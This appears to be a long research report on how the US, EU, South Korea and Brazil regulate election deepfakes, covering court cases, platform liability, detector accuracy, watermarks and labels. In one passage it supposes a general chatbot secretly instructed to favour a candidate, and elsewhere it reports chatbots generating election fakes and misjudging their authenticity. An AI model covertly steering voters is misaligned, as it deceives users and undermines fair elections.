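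Supporters of the law say it only requires disclosure, KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court* (2026) reported. Bartel's lawyers objected to both the disclaimer and the law's exemptions. They argued that established media could spread deepfakes while independent speakers couldn't, according to Kiowa County Press' *Digitally altered political mailers spur lawsuit over Montana AI law*.

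The commissioner, Chris Gallus, announced the day before the August court hearing that the mailers were satire and that he would dismiss all three complaints. He wrote that the mailers used "humorous or outlandish images" to criticise voting records. A press release from Bartel's side, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Montana Election Regulator Concedes HLLI Client's AI Political Mailers Are Protected Satire* (2026), accused the state of trying to avoid a ruling.

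On September 16, the judge held that the promised dismissals hadn't ended the dispute, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*. She found that the law restricted speech by content and viewpoint and wasn't narrow enough. Her injunction protects only Bartel and his committee, so Montana could still enforce the law against everyone else in the midterms.

By November 2026, challengers had defeated the laws in California and Hawaii and won a limited order in Montana, while Minnesota's law had survived without a ruling on free speech. Rules in most other states haven't faced a comparable challenge. The rulings came from trial judges, whose decisions don't bind courts elsewhere. They suggest that a plain ban is hard to defend, but it is less clear whether states can require a short disclaimer on ads that campaigns pay for.

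### Why platforms are harder to regulate

A state that can't easily identify who made a deepfake may prefer to regulate the platform that carries it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, usually prevents this. It bars courts from treating a website as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, and it overrides conflicting state laws. Because keeping or removing a post is a publisher's decision, a state generally can't penalise a platform for leaving a user's deepfake up.

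California's other 2024 law, AB 2655, would have required large platforms to block deceptive material about candidates near elections. Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025) reports that Mendez struck it down in August 2025 after X and others challenged it. He relied on Section 230, so he did not need to decide the free speech question. According to MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law*, California has asked the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, to revive the law. The two sides filed their briefs in January and March 2026, and the court had apparently not ruled by August.

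X made the same argument against Minnesota's ban, but Judge Laura Provinzino ruled in December 2025 that the company had no standing to raise it, according to MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law*. The ban covers only people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election result, and X, according to its own filings, doesn't care why its users post deepfakes. X has since amended its complaint. In September 2026 the state asked the judge to dismiss that version too, arguing that X still faces no credible threat of prosecution, according to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*. If the state is right, the ban poses little legal risk to platforms and therefore does little to get deepfakes removed.

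Section 230 doesn't protect the person who made the fake. It may not protect a company whose own chatbot produced the fake either, because the company arguably supplied the material itself. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, which covers most western states, held that a company can't appeal immediately when a judge denies it Section 230 immunity. EFF's *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* (2026) criticised the decision for exposing websites to long and costly lawsuits.

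### Intimate images

Congress can impose duties on platforms that states can't, and it has done so for sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which Donald Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against those that don't.

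Under this law, an American candidate in Cara Hunter's position could ask a public platform to remove the video without first finding out who made it. That would help much less with copies in private messages, and the 48 hours allowed for removal is a long time in the last week of a campaign. The criminal offence covers a fake of an adult only if a reasonable person couldn't distinguish it from a real image and what it shows isn't "a matter of public concern". When the victim is a politician, a defendant might argue that the fake is a matter of public concern, though a fabricated sex video shows nothing that the public needs to know. Pictures that put a woman in a bikini, like many of those Grok made, are probably not intimate enough to count.

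Minnesota went further in May 2026 and banned AI "nudification", which means using software to undress people in pictures. The law applies to the companies that provide the technology. Only one of 198 legislators voted against it. xAI, Elon Musk's company that makes Grok, sued to block it five days before it took effect. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026) reports the judge's view that a company that truly feared irreparable harm would have acted sooner.

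Late filing thus helped Minnesota defend both of its laws. The nudification ban probably has better long-term prospects, because a fake nude expresses much less political opinion than an attack ad. A guest on MPR News (2026) said in July that the state had a stronger case for this ban than California did for its election law.

### Federal pressure on the states

The US Justice Department supported Musk's company in the nudification case, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). This was in line with an executive order Trump had signed in December 2025 against state AI laws that his administration considered burdensome. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list them. He also threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them.

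An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a judge to strike it down or Congress to override it. It has had little need to challenge election deepfake laws, since private plaintiffs have brought the main cases against them. Its policy could still discourage states from passing new ones.

In the Senate, the main proposal is the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, from the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican Josh Hawley. It would ban deceptive AI-generated media of candidates for federal office and let the candidates depicted sue. A related bill, the AI Transparency in Elections Act, would require disclaimers on federal ads made substantially with AI. A Senate committee approved both in May 2024, but Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, blocked them on the floor that July. Klobuchar introduced the ban again in 2025, and Congress had not passed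 it by the midterms. Any bill still pending will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

A federal ban would cover every state and avoid the Section 230 problem, because Congress can make exceptions to its own law, but it would face the same free-speech test as California's ban. Letting only the affected candidate sue, as Klobuchar and Hawley propose, would answer one of Mendez's objections but not his point that the state should first try measures that restrict less speech.

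### Whether the laws changed behaviour in 2026

In the best-known comparison, between two Senate races, the Senate Leadership Fund ran unlabelled deepfakes of Jon Ossoff in Georgia, which doesn't require a notice, while Front Line Action labelled its ad against Abdul El-Sayed in Michigan, which does. The difference is consistent with Michigan's law working, but the ads had different sponsors, who might have made the same choices in any state.

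But in Texas, which has no disclosure law, Paxton, Kat Wall and the Republican Senate committee all labelled AI ads, though John Cornyn didn't label his video of Wesley Hunt. Sponsors may label ads to meet a platform's rules, to support a later claim of satire, or because they use the same template in every state.

Although 31 states have some kind of rule, only 27% of AI ads in the Wesleyan Media Project's October count had a disclaimer. That share is a poor test of the rules because the ads weren't spread evenly across the country, some ran before the periods when the rules apply, and some used AI in trivial ways that a state might not require anyone to label. A better test would track the same sponsors before and after those periods begin. If Minnesota's law deters people, realistic fakes of candidates there should become rarer starting 90 days before an election, with no matching drop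 in states without a ban.

New York requires a label on materially deceptive political media, but this didn't deter everyone. Jonathan Rinaldi first posted his video of Andrew Hevesi without a label, and the state's Democrats accused Bruce Blakeman of leaving one off an ad. In Montana, a court order may have weakened the deterrent effect of the state's law against AI deepfakes in campaign ads. Ambarian (2026), in *Judge restricts enforcement of Montana law against AI 'deepfakes' in campaign ads*, expected that voters there could see more AI in the last weeks of the campaign.

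Slow enforcement would weaken these laws even if courts upheld them. In Montana, one candidate complained about Bartel's mailers on April 20, and Gallus announced his conclusion on August 20, eleven weeks after the June primary. If he had found the mailers illegal, the candidates they targeted would have learned it only after the vote.

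## Election rules in the European Union, South Korea and Brazil

Ken Paxton's ad of James Talarico scribbling in a Bible would have fallen under different rules abroad. South Korea bans campaigning with realistic AI fakes in the 90 days before a vote, even if they carry a notice, and Paxton's campaign posted the ad eight weeks before the vote. The Korean test is whether the pictures and sound are hard to distinguish from real ones, so it would matter less that no candidate would behave that way on camera. Brazil's decision would also have depended mostly on how realistic the ad was. The European Union would probably have allowed the ad but required a notice from the start, instead of after 20 seconds. Paxton couldn't have paid Facebook or YouTube to show it there, because their owners no longer sell political ads in the EU.

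| | European Union | South Korea | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic fakes of candidates | Legal with a label, unless national law forbids them | Banned for 90 days before a vote; label required earlier | Banned in campaign material |
| Who must act | Advertisers, large platforms, AI companies and professional users of AI | Anyone campaigning; platforms, when officials ask | Campaigns, platforms and chatbot companies |
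| How fast | No fixed deadline for removing a fake; 48 hours for complaints about ads in the last month | Platforms must delete "without delay" | Immediate removal; court orders can allow less than 24 hours |
| Who enforces | European Commission and national authorities | National Election Commission, police and prosecutors | Electoral courts |
| Heaviest penalty | Fines based on worldwide turnover | Seven years in prison | Loss of candidacy or office |

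### The European Union's advertising rules

The EU has no general ban on election deepfakes. It relies on separate laws for political advertising, online platforms and AI systems.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024) covers political advertising and has applied in full since October 10, 2025, according to the European Commission. Political ads at every level, down to local elections, must carry a label and show who paid, what they cost and whether they use targeting. Online, sponsors can target people only with data that those people supplied and separately agreed to have used for political ads, and can't build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnicity or political opinions. In the three months before a vote, companies may not sell political ads to sponsors from outside the EU, except foreign residents who have the right to vote.

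PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* connects the law to fears of foreign interference. The ban on foreign sponsors would do little against a network like Storm-1516, which spread its videos through bots and sympathetic accounts and didn't need to buy ads openly. The labels identify the sponsor but don't show whether the pictures are real.

The law's largest effect so far is probably an unintended one, the decision by Google and Meta to stop selling political ads in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025, and both complained that the rules were too hard to apply. They decided before the Commission had issued its guidelines, which Agence Europe's *European Commission publishes guidelines before new regulation comes into force* dates to October 8, 2025, two days before the law took full effect.

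Their withdrawal removed a channel that American sponsors of deepfakes used heavily in 2026, but it also made it harder for lawful speakers to reach an audience. New parties can no longer buy ads on Facebook, which puts them at a disadvantage against politicians who already have a million followers and hardly need ads. The law also treats some ads about legislation as political. *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, a Wikipedia article, describes warnings that this could discourage campaigns on abortion or domestic violence.

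Defenders of the law can reply that it permits all these ads and requires only openness about who is behind them. Meta and Google chose to stop selling them, and other publishers can still sell them. This is a good answer to the charge of censorship, but it is less useful to a small charity that relied on Facebook.

### Unpaid posts and the AI Act

The Digital Services Act also covers posts that nobody paid to promote. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have to assess whether their services put elections at risk and reduce any risks they find, for instance by labelling deepfakes. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Whether a false video of a candidate is illegal depends on national law, not the Act. If the video is legal, the platform applies its own policies.

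The fake bulletin announcing Catherine Connolly's withdrawal from Ireland's presidential race was an early test, two weeks after the EU's advertising rules took full effect. Those rules were little help because the video was an ordinary post, not a paid advertisement. Ireland's Electoral Commission contacted Facebook, but the video had already spread widely. A Euractiv headline collected by the OECD included the phrase "slow enforcement", and an Irish Independent columnist called the watchdogs powerless.

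Formal investigations are slower still. Romania's constitutional court annulled a presidential election in December 2024, and that month the Commission opened a case on whether TikTok had done enough to limit the risks. Romanians voted again in May 2025, before the Commission had reached a decision. The best defence of this slow process is that the Act is meant to make platforms prepare before elections, and that giving officials the power to order quick removals would force them to decide in mid-campaign which political claims were true. That is a real danger, but a slow process still comes too late for a candidate whose supporters wrongly believe she has quit.

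The AI Act also requires people who use AI professionally, including campaigns, to disclose deepfakes no later than when viewers first see them. The notice can be less intrusive on obvious satire, and a private person who makes a deepfake as a hobby is exempt. Companies that provide generative AI must put a machine-readable mark in what their systems produce.

In 2026 the EU changed some of the Act's deadlines in a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The vote was 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). The changes took effect on July 27, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports. The dates that matter for elections are now:

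- **August 2, 2026:** the duty to disclose deepfakes began to apply. ComplexDiscovery lists the Act's transparency duties among those that the changes left largely alone.
- **December 2, 2026:** AI systems already on the market before August 2 had to start marking their output, four months later than newer systems, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026).
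- **December 2, 2027:** the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems begin, 16 months later than planned. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls this the most important change in practice.

The EU AI Act's high-risk category includes AI systems meant to influence an election or how people vote. Their makers will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. A text bot built to win votes, like the one in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, would probably qualify, while software that only plans canvassers' routes would not. A general chatbot with secret instructions to favour a candidate should qualify too, but regulators would have to discover the instructions first. None of these duties will apply until after France's presidential election, due in April 2027.

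### South Korea's 90-day ban

South Korea's legislature added deepfake rules to the Public Official Election Act in December 2023. They ban making, sharing or posting AI-generated sound, images or video for campaigning in the 90 days before an election if they are hard to distinguish from real ones. Before that period, campaign deepfakes must be labeled. The ban covers flattering deepfakes as well as attacks, so a candidate can't post a realistic AI video of herself greeting crowds she never met. For the local elections of June 3, 2026, the ban began on March 5.

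The National Election Commission enforces the law by looking for violations and asking platforms to delete the content. It can also warn the person responsible, ask for an investigation or file a criminal complaint. Separately, Digital Today reports that the communications regulator and platforms met to organise voluntary measures that would last until the local elections were over.

The commission found 129 illegal deepfakes in the first 19 days after the rules took effect in January 2024, according to The Korea Herald's *Election watchdog busts political deepfakes ahead of South Korea's April general election* (2024). It made 10,510 deletion requests for the presidential election of June 2025. By May 28, 2026, six days before that year's local elections, it had made more than 10,300 requests for those elections, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Surge in Election Campaign 'Deepfake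 Posts' Violations*.

Like the incident databases' totals, these counts depend on how thoroughly people search. One video posted 50 times could presumably lead to 50 requests. Local elections also involve thousands of candidates, so a similar total could mean fewer fakes per race.

Criminal cases are rare. When the 2026 total stood at 8,832 requests, the commission had filed two criminal complaints, asked for one investigation and issued 32 warnings, or about one of these measures for every 250 requests, according to *Deepfakes, real votes*. By May 31, it had filed 270 criminal complaints over election offences of all kinds (Yang, 2026). *Police identify over 4,000 election law suspects in local election crackdown* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that police identified 4,191 suspects, also for all offences.

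In one of the deepfake complaints, the commission reported a candidate named Park to police on February 9 for spreading false information. He withdrew from the race two weeks later. OECD's *First Legal Action in South Korea Against Deepfake Election Misinformation* (2026) describes the report as the first of its kind against a candidate. The commission had already filed a complaint over deepfake campaigning in the 2025 presidential race (OECD's *Korean Election Commission Takes Legal Action Over Deepfake Election Ads* (2025)). In the 2026 race for governor of Gyeongnam, police investigated allegations that one candidate's campaign had made deepfakes to defame an opponent, possibly with help from public officials (OECD's *AI Deepfake Videos Used for Election Misinformation* (2026)).

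Foreign platforms don't always comply with deletion requests. The Asia Business Daily's *Rep. Jung Heeyong* reports that 11,105 illegal election posts of all kinds were still online, some after nearly four years. Facebook and Instagram accounted for 8,338 of them, or 9.5% of the posts that officials had asked the two services to delete. The figure for X was 10.3%. The three platforms had therefore removed about nine in ten, but it is unclear from these percentages whether they did so before people voted.

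The more serious objection is that the ban forbids speech that deceives nobody. A candidate who posts a realistic AI video in April breaks the law, even if the video is clearly labeled and everything in it is true. Officials decide what is too realistic, and judges rarely review those decisions because nearly every case ends with a deletion request.

Supporters can answer that the ban is temporary and applies equally to all parties, and that a candidate can still make the same argument in text, a cartoon or a real video. They can also say that a fixed rule leaves officials less room for favouritism than a rule against misleading content, because officials don't have to decide whether a political claim is true. I accept that reasoning for a forged confession of bribery, but it doesn't justify making it a crime to publish a video, labelled as AI-generated, of a candidate reading her own manifesto.

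### Brazil's electoral court

Brazil's Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the campaign rules and judges cases under them. It introduced its main rules on AI in *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024). Campaign material made with AI must carry a prominent notice naming the technology, at the start of an audio message and as a watermark on a picture. Small quality improvements are exempt, as is the old custom of combining candidates and supporters in one photograph.

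Brazil bans campaigns from using deepfakes to help or hurt a candidate, even if the deepfake is labelled or the person shown has agreed to it. The ban covers synthetic audio or video that creates or changes the face or voice of a person, whether alive, dead or fictitious. A candidate who breaks this rule can lose the right to run or, if already elected, the office. Campaigns may use labelled chatbots, but the bots may not pretend to be the candidate, so an American-style text bot that imitates a candidate would be illegal.

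Platforms share liability if they fail to remove certain material immediately, including AI content without the required label. The court also requires platforms that sell political ads to keep a detailed public archive of them. Google stopped selling such ads in Brazil in 2024 and later in the EU.

The TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) added several rules for the general election of October 2026:

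- From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, nobody may post new AI content using the image or voice of a candidate or public figure, even with a label.
- Platforms that know of a removal order must also take down copies of the same material without waiting for another order.
- If manipulation is too hard for the accuser to prove, a judge can make the accused explain how they used AI and show that the content is true.
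- Chatbots may not recommend or rank candidates, even when users ask, or create sexual images of them.

The judges approved the changes unanimously (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). The 72-hour rule addresses fakes timed like the Slovak recording, and platforms can apply it without determining whether the content is false. However, anonymous forgers will ignore the rule, and it restricts some lawful speech by campaigns that comply.

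In *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet*, written for Brazilian civil-society groups, Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues (2026) welcomed the chatbot rule. They cited a survey in which 9.7% of Brazilians used AI chatbots as a source of information. They also approved of a new right to an explanation and an appeal when platforms remove certain paid posts, though they thought it too narrow. They had reservations about the 72-hour period and the shift in the burden of proof.

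Shifting the burden of proof is meant to catch forgers, but it could also help politicians dismiss genuine recordings as fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. Suppose a voter posts a genuine recording of a candidate asking for a bribe, and the candidate sues, calling it a deepfake. If the judge finds that manipulation would be too hard to prove, the voter may have to prove that the recording is authentic. Judges have to give reasons for shifting the burden, which should prevent the worst uses, and the resolution lets courts bring in university experts.

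### What the court did in 2026

Fact-checkers at Agência Lupa and researchers at FAAP, a university in São Paulo, found at least 40 AI-generated political videos and images that went viral between February and June 2026. Detection tools often failed to identify them, according to the OECD's *AI-Generated Political Deepfakes Spread Misinformation Ahead of Brazil's Election*. The Brazilian count includes only viral items from before the official campaign began, so it can't be compared directly with South Korea's thousands of deletion requests.

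The best-known case involved former president Jair Bolsonaro, who was under house arrest after a court sentenced him to 27 years for leading a coup attempt. On July 25 an AI version of him appeared at his party's convention and endorsed his son Flávio for president. Under the 2024 rule, Jair Bolsonaro's consent would not have been a defence.

On September 1 Brazil's electoral court voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio Bolsonaro over a video. The majority treated it as part of a private event before he was officially a candidate, rather than a public political ad (Savarese, 2026, *Brazil's electoral court sets new standards for AI deepfakes*). The judges ruled that AI content counts as a banned deepfake only if it is realistic enough to pass for a real recording, alters a person's image or voice, and is campaign advertising (Meio News, 2026, *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado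 deepfake*). The majority also looked for plausibility (Coura, 2026, *TSE define critérios para alcance de deepfake e livra PL de punição*). Ribeiro (2026), in *Brazil's electoral court defines deepfakes. And lets one go*, called the video the most talked-about deepfake of the election.

The ruling could affect more than 50 other cases, some over faked endorsements or invented polls, according to Jornal de Brasília's *TSE julga proibição de deepfakes e pode impactar mais de 50 ações* (2026). The ruling gave campaigns a clearer test, but only about five weeks before the October 4 vote. A convention speech endorsing a presidential candidate is an odd example of a private event, since the press was bound to attend.

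Three weeks later the court ordered the same candidate, Flávio Bolsonaro, to delete a deepfake video or pay a fine. The video linked the son of his opponent, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, to embezzlement at the social security agency (Tarde's *TSE manda apagar vídeo de Flávio Bolsonaro que associa Lulinha a desvios* (2026)). The order came 12 days before the vote, early enough to limit the video's audience.

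Punishment takes longer. On May 8, 2026, 18 months after Evandro Leitão was elected mayor of Fortaleza, the TSE (2026) upheld a fine against him over a deepfake from his 2024 campaign. The judges called the ban "objective", which suggests they didn't require proof of intent to deceive. If fines are the usual result, the threat of losing office may deter few candidates.

Campaigns also use the rules against each other. In August, the TSE ruled on a complaint about an unlabelled AI video mocking the Bolsonaro camp. A pro-Lula account with about 727,000 followers had posted the video, which had received only 30,600 views. Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* reports that researchers found 403 electoral rulings on deepfakes since 2020. The 356% increase in rulings given in the headline could come from more deepfakes, more lawsuits or both.

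Critics object most to the court's power. The same judges write the rules, interpret them and order removals, and a single vote decided the Bolsonaro case. The rules also overlap. Three election-law specialists, Coura, Liz and Gomes, argue in *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa* that similar AI content may need only a label or may be illegal, because generators can now produce from scratch what once required altering a real video. The September test settles some of these cases, but judges still have plenty of discretion to decide what is "realistic enough".

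Kassio Nunes Marques, the judge who drafted the 2026 rules, answered that they were meant to let debate flourish, not to threaten candidates or cool down the contest. The court held public hearings and received 326 suggestions on the advertising rules. It also publishes its removal decisions in a searchable archive and has ruled both for and against Flávio Bolsonaro. These checks are useful but don't replace review by an independent body.

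Platforms also object to being held responsible for detecting fakes. An expert quoted by The Rio Times asked how Instagram could be expected to detect fakes that even the federal police struggle to identify. Lupa and FAAP's results support his point. A platform that is liable for missing a fake, but not for deleting a genuine video, has an incentive to delete anything doubtful. Making platforms liable only after a specific complaint would reduce that incentive, but some fakes would stay up longer.

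### Constitutional limits and policy choices

American courts would probably reject the South Korean and Brazilian bans, because they cover flattering fakes as well as hostile ones and so restrict more speech than the California law that Judge Mendez struck down. Two of Brazil's rules would be especially hard to defend: the 72-hour rule, because it applies to labelled and truthful content, and the chatbot rule, because it forbids a company to answer a political question.

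Other constitutions give legislators more room to restrict speech. South Korea's allows laws to limit rights for public order or welfare, as long as they don't destroy the essence of the right. In 2011, however, the country's Constitutional Court stopped the state from applying a 180-day restriction on election material to ordinary online posts. Brazil's constitution protects free expression but forbids anonymity, whereas the US Supreme Court has protected anonymous political leaflets.

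The EU's decision not to ban election deepfakes was mostly a matter of policy, since European human-rights law allows proportionate limits on speech. A 2018 French law lets judges act within 48 hours against certain false claims spread on a massive scale before a national election.

Several gaps in American law are also policy choices. Congress could amend Section 230 to make platforms responsible for some election fakes, though a duty to remove lawful political speech would face a constitutional challenge. Disclosure rules have better prospects, since the Supreme Court upheld disclaimers on political ads in 2010. Congress could require a public archive showing the cost and targeting of online ads, but it would have to draft the law carefully, because a federal appeals court in 2019 blocked Maryland from imposing similar duties on newspapers' websites. American law is already stricter than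 the EU's on foreign money, since it bans foreigners from paying for election ads at any time of year.

The speed of enforcement depends on both constitutional law and the design of the enforcing agency. American judges are very reluctant to order someone to stop speaking before a full hearing, which rules out much of what Brazil's electoral court does in a day. But Congress chose the structure of the Federal Election Commission, which the Constitution doesn't require. The commission has six seats, no more than three of them for one party, and four members must agree before it can act.

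## Detection, labels and the safeguards of AI companies

Courts and regulators usually act after a fake has spread, but technical safeguards can work earlier. AI companies can build models that refuse to make fakes and can mark files as AI-made, and platforms can scan uploads with detection software. Refusals and marks only help if the forger uses a product from a company that has adopted them. Detection software can be run on any file, but the file often comes from a tool that the software's developers have never seen.

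### How well detectors do on real political fakes

A detector checks pictures or sound for traces that generative software tends to leave, and gives each file a score. The user chooses the score above which a file counts as fake. Researchers often rate detectors by AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen real file. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 100%.

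Lin and colleagues tested detectors on 232 images and 173 videos posted between 2018 and September 2025, drawn from the Political Deepfakes Incidents Database. Ten hired annotators judged which were real, and specialists in political deepfakes reviewed the doubtful cases. The best of 15 detectors from universities and a US defence research programme reached an AUC of 74.8% on images and 73.7% on videos. Two of the government-funded detectors did worse than guessing on images.

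Commercial tools did better on images. Reality Defender's tool classified 93.5% of the images correctly. But about 86% of the images were fake, so a program that called every image fake would have scored higher than five of the nine commercial image tools. All three commercial tools tested on video also did worse than a program that called every video fake. Several companies advertise accuracy of 98% or more, but four of the tools in the test scored below 65%.

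Most detectors are trained on laboratory datasets, which tend to contain clear, well-lit faces and fakes from a few known generators. Political fakes online can differ from these because social media platforms shrink and compress posts, forgers use many kinds of software, and the fake may show a protest or a ballot box with no face in the foreground.

*CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) tested six published detectors on political video without retraining them on it. The test set combined 10,800 clips of invented politicians, made with eight open video models, with 2,632 real clips of speeches, briefings, legislatures and protests. The detectors reached AUCs of only 44.8% to 78.1%. One of them, STREAM, scored 98.5% on a general collection of AI video but 71.4% on the political clips.

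The fakes in CivicBench were made for the test, so detectors may score differently on clips that forgers post. The researchers' own detector, Tau-Anchor, scored 94.1% on CivicBench but only 71.5% on a separate set of official statements and fakes. The researchers also found that changes too small for people to notice could make most published detectors miss a fake or flag a genuine recording.

### Why most warnings can be wrong

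Detectors also raise false alarms. The published detectors in the CivicBench study were set to flag 5% of real clips, but they flagged between 10.6% and 15.1% of the real political footage. In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) found that the five tools they tested for NewsGuard classified authentic images as AI-generated 13.3% of the time, and one tool did so 40% of the time.

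Even a 5% error rate produces a lot of false alarms when fakes are rare. Suppose a platform scans 100,000 political clips, of which 1,000 are fake, and uses Tau-Anchor set to flag 5% of real clips. At that setting, it caught 77.9% of the fakes in CivicBench. The platform would get:

- 1,000 × 0.779 = 779 correct warnings
- 99,000 × 0.05 = 4,950 false alarms

About 86% of the warnings would be wrong. The detector would have to flag fewer than 0.8% of real clips, and still catch as many fakes, for even half of its warnings to be right.

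The same detector would be much more useful to a journalist with 100 suspicious clips, half of them fake. It would flag about 39 of the fakes and two or three of the real clips, so roughly 94% of its warnings would be right. This is a good reason to use detectors to check clips that somebody already doubts, not to delete posts automatically. Lead Stories used a detector this way on the videos accusing James Talarico.

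When a detector wrongly flags a genuine recording as AI-generated, the error can also help a politician who wants to deny the recording. The politician's denial alone may not persuade many people, but a screenshot of the detector's result looks like independent evidence.

### Asking a chatbot whether a picture is real

Many voters will ask a chatbot before they look for a specialist tool. In Lin and colleagues' test, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest AUC of any system, 96.6% on images and 85.3% on videos, which means its scores separated real from fake fairly well. But its verdicts were right for only 84.6% of the images and 68.8% of the videos, because its threshold for calling something fake was in the wrong place, and ordinary users can't adjust it.

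The Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University, got much worse results in a study it ran between February and August 2026. Its researchers generated fake election material with AI tools and then asked chatbots whether it was authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even when they had made the images themselves. Lawrence Norden, one of the study's researchers, said in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms* (Hendrix, 2026) that some answers connected a fake picture to a real event or credited it to a real photographer.

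The age of the pictures may explain much of the difference. Lin and colleagues used images that had already circulated, and fact-checkers had written about some of them, so a chatbot with web search could find the answer. Nobody had written about the Brennan Center's new fakes. If this explanation is right, chatbots will be least reliable in the first hours after a fake appears, when voters most need help. Chatbots also have trouble with real pictures: in a Columbia University test, seven of them failed to identify where ten news photographs came from (AFP story carried by RNZ, 2025).

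### Marks added when a file is made

Software can identify an AI-generated picture without guessing if the company whose tool made it left a mark in it. A watermark is a faint pattern in the picture or sound itself that people don't notice but the right software can read. Google's version is called SynthID. Provenance data is information attached to the file that records how and with what tool it was made. The main standard for this data comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Bernard (2026) reports in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* that OpenAI now adds both SynthID and C2PA data to the media its products generate.

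A valid mark is much better evidence of AI generation than a detector's score, because a camera won't produce such a mark by accident. A missing mark proves very little. OpenAI acknowledges that a determined person can remove these marks, and websites can also strip attached data when they process an upload. The open models used for CivicBench add no mark that a detector could rely on, and cheapfakes are made without an AI generator. Lin and colleagues worry that if platforms label only marked files, users will assume that everything else is genuine.

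Since August 2, 2026, California's AI Transparency Act has required companies whose generative tools have at least a million monthly users to put provenance data in the images, video and audio they produce. The companies must also give the public a free tool for checking whether a file came from their system.

Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reports the first check of compliance. Journalists and the human-rights group WITNESS examined 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector. Only one of the other six had a tool that recognised every test image from its own generator.

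Norden described to Hendrix another problem that better compliance wouldn't solve. The law doesn't require one company's marks to be readable by another company's tools. A voter who finds a suspicious picture doesn't know which company's AI made it, so they may have to try one detector after another. A shared standard, or a single tool that reads every company's marks, would fix this.

Chatbots could check for marks whenever someone uploads a picture, so that voters don't have to. Norden said Gemini was the only one his team had found doing this after the law took effect. Its answers became more accurate and more cautious, and included a note that the absence of a mark didn't settle whether a picture was AI-generated. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in October that most chatbots still weren't looking for the marks.

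Social media platforms matter more, because few people will look up a picture they don't find suspicious. Meta uses C2PA data to identify AI-made posts, and YouTube lets politicians search for videos that use their likeness. But platforms often fail to pass the information on. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with provenance data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real footage, and they had to open the video's description to see this. A 2025 amendment to California's law is due to require large platforms to look for provenance data and show it to users from January 2027.

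### What a label does to viewers

Even a correct label can mislead if viewers misunderstand it. The foundation of the AAPC, the political consultants' association, added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos. *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026), from the polling site FiftyPlusOne, reports that viewers paid closer attention to videos with noticeable disclaimers but trusted the content less and were less receptive to the message. It gives a single result for all the videos and no figures, so the disclaimers may have reduced trust and receptiveness more for the fake videos than for the real ones.

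In a 2024 experiment, Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines to nearly 5,000 people in the United States and Britain. An "AI-generated" label made people rate a headline as less accurate, whether it was true or false and whether a person or an AI had written it. The label lowered ratings about a third as much as one calling the headline false. Many participants apparently took "AI-generated" as a mild warning that the story was untrue.

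Labels also have less effect on what people do than on what they believe. Chloe Wittenberg and colleagues tested several labels for misleading AI-made images on 7,579 Americans. Every label reduced belief in the post's claim, but those that mentioned only the use of AI did little to reduce people's stated willingness to engage with the post.

If a label lowers belief in true and false material equally, it doesn't help viewers tell them apart. Suppose a voter sees 100 labelled ads, 70 with an accurate claim and 30 with a false one, and the label cuts the chance of believing each claim by ten percentage points. On average, the voter will believe three fewer false claims but also seven fewer true ones. This isn't clearly an improvement, though it could be if the false claims were accusations of crime and the true ones were about road repairs.

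A label should correct the specific false impression that an ad creates. In the Republican Senate committee's ad, an AI-generated Talarico reads out posts that the real Talarico wrote. A viewer who sees only "AI-generated" may conclude that the posts are fake too. A notice that Talarico never recorded the video but did write the posts would correct the false impression without casting doubt on them.

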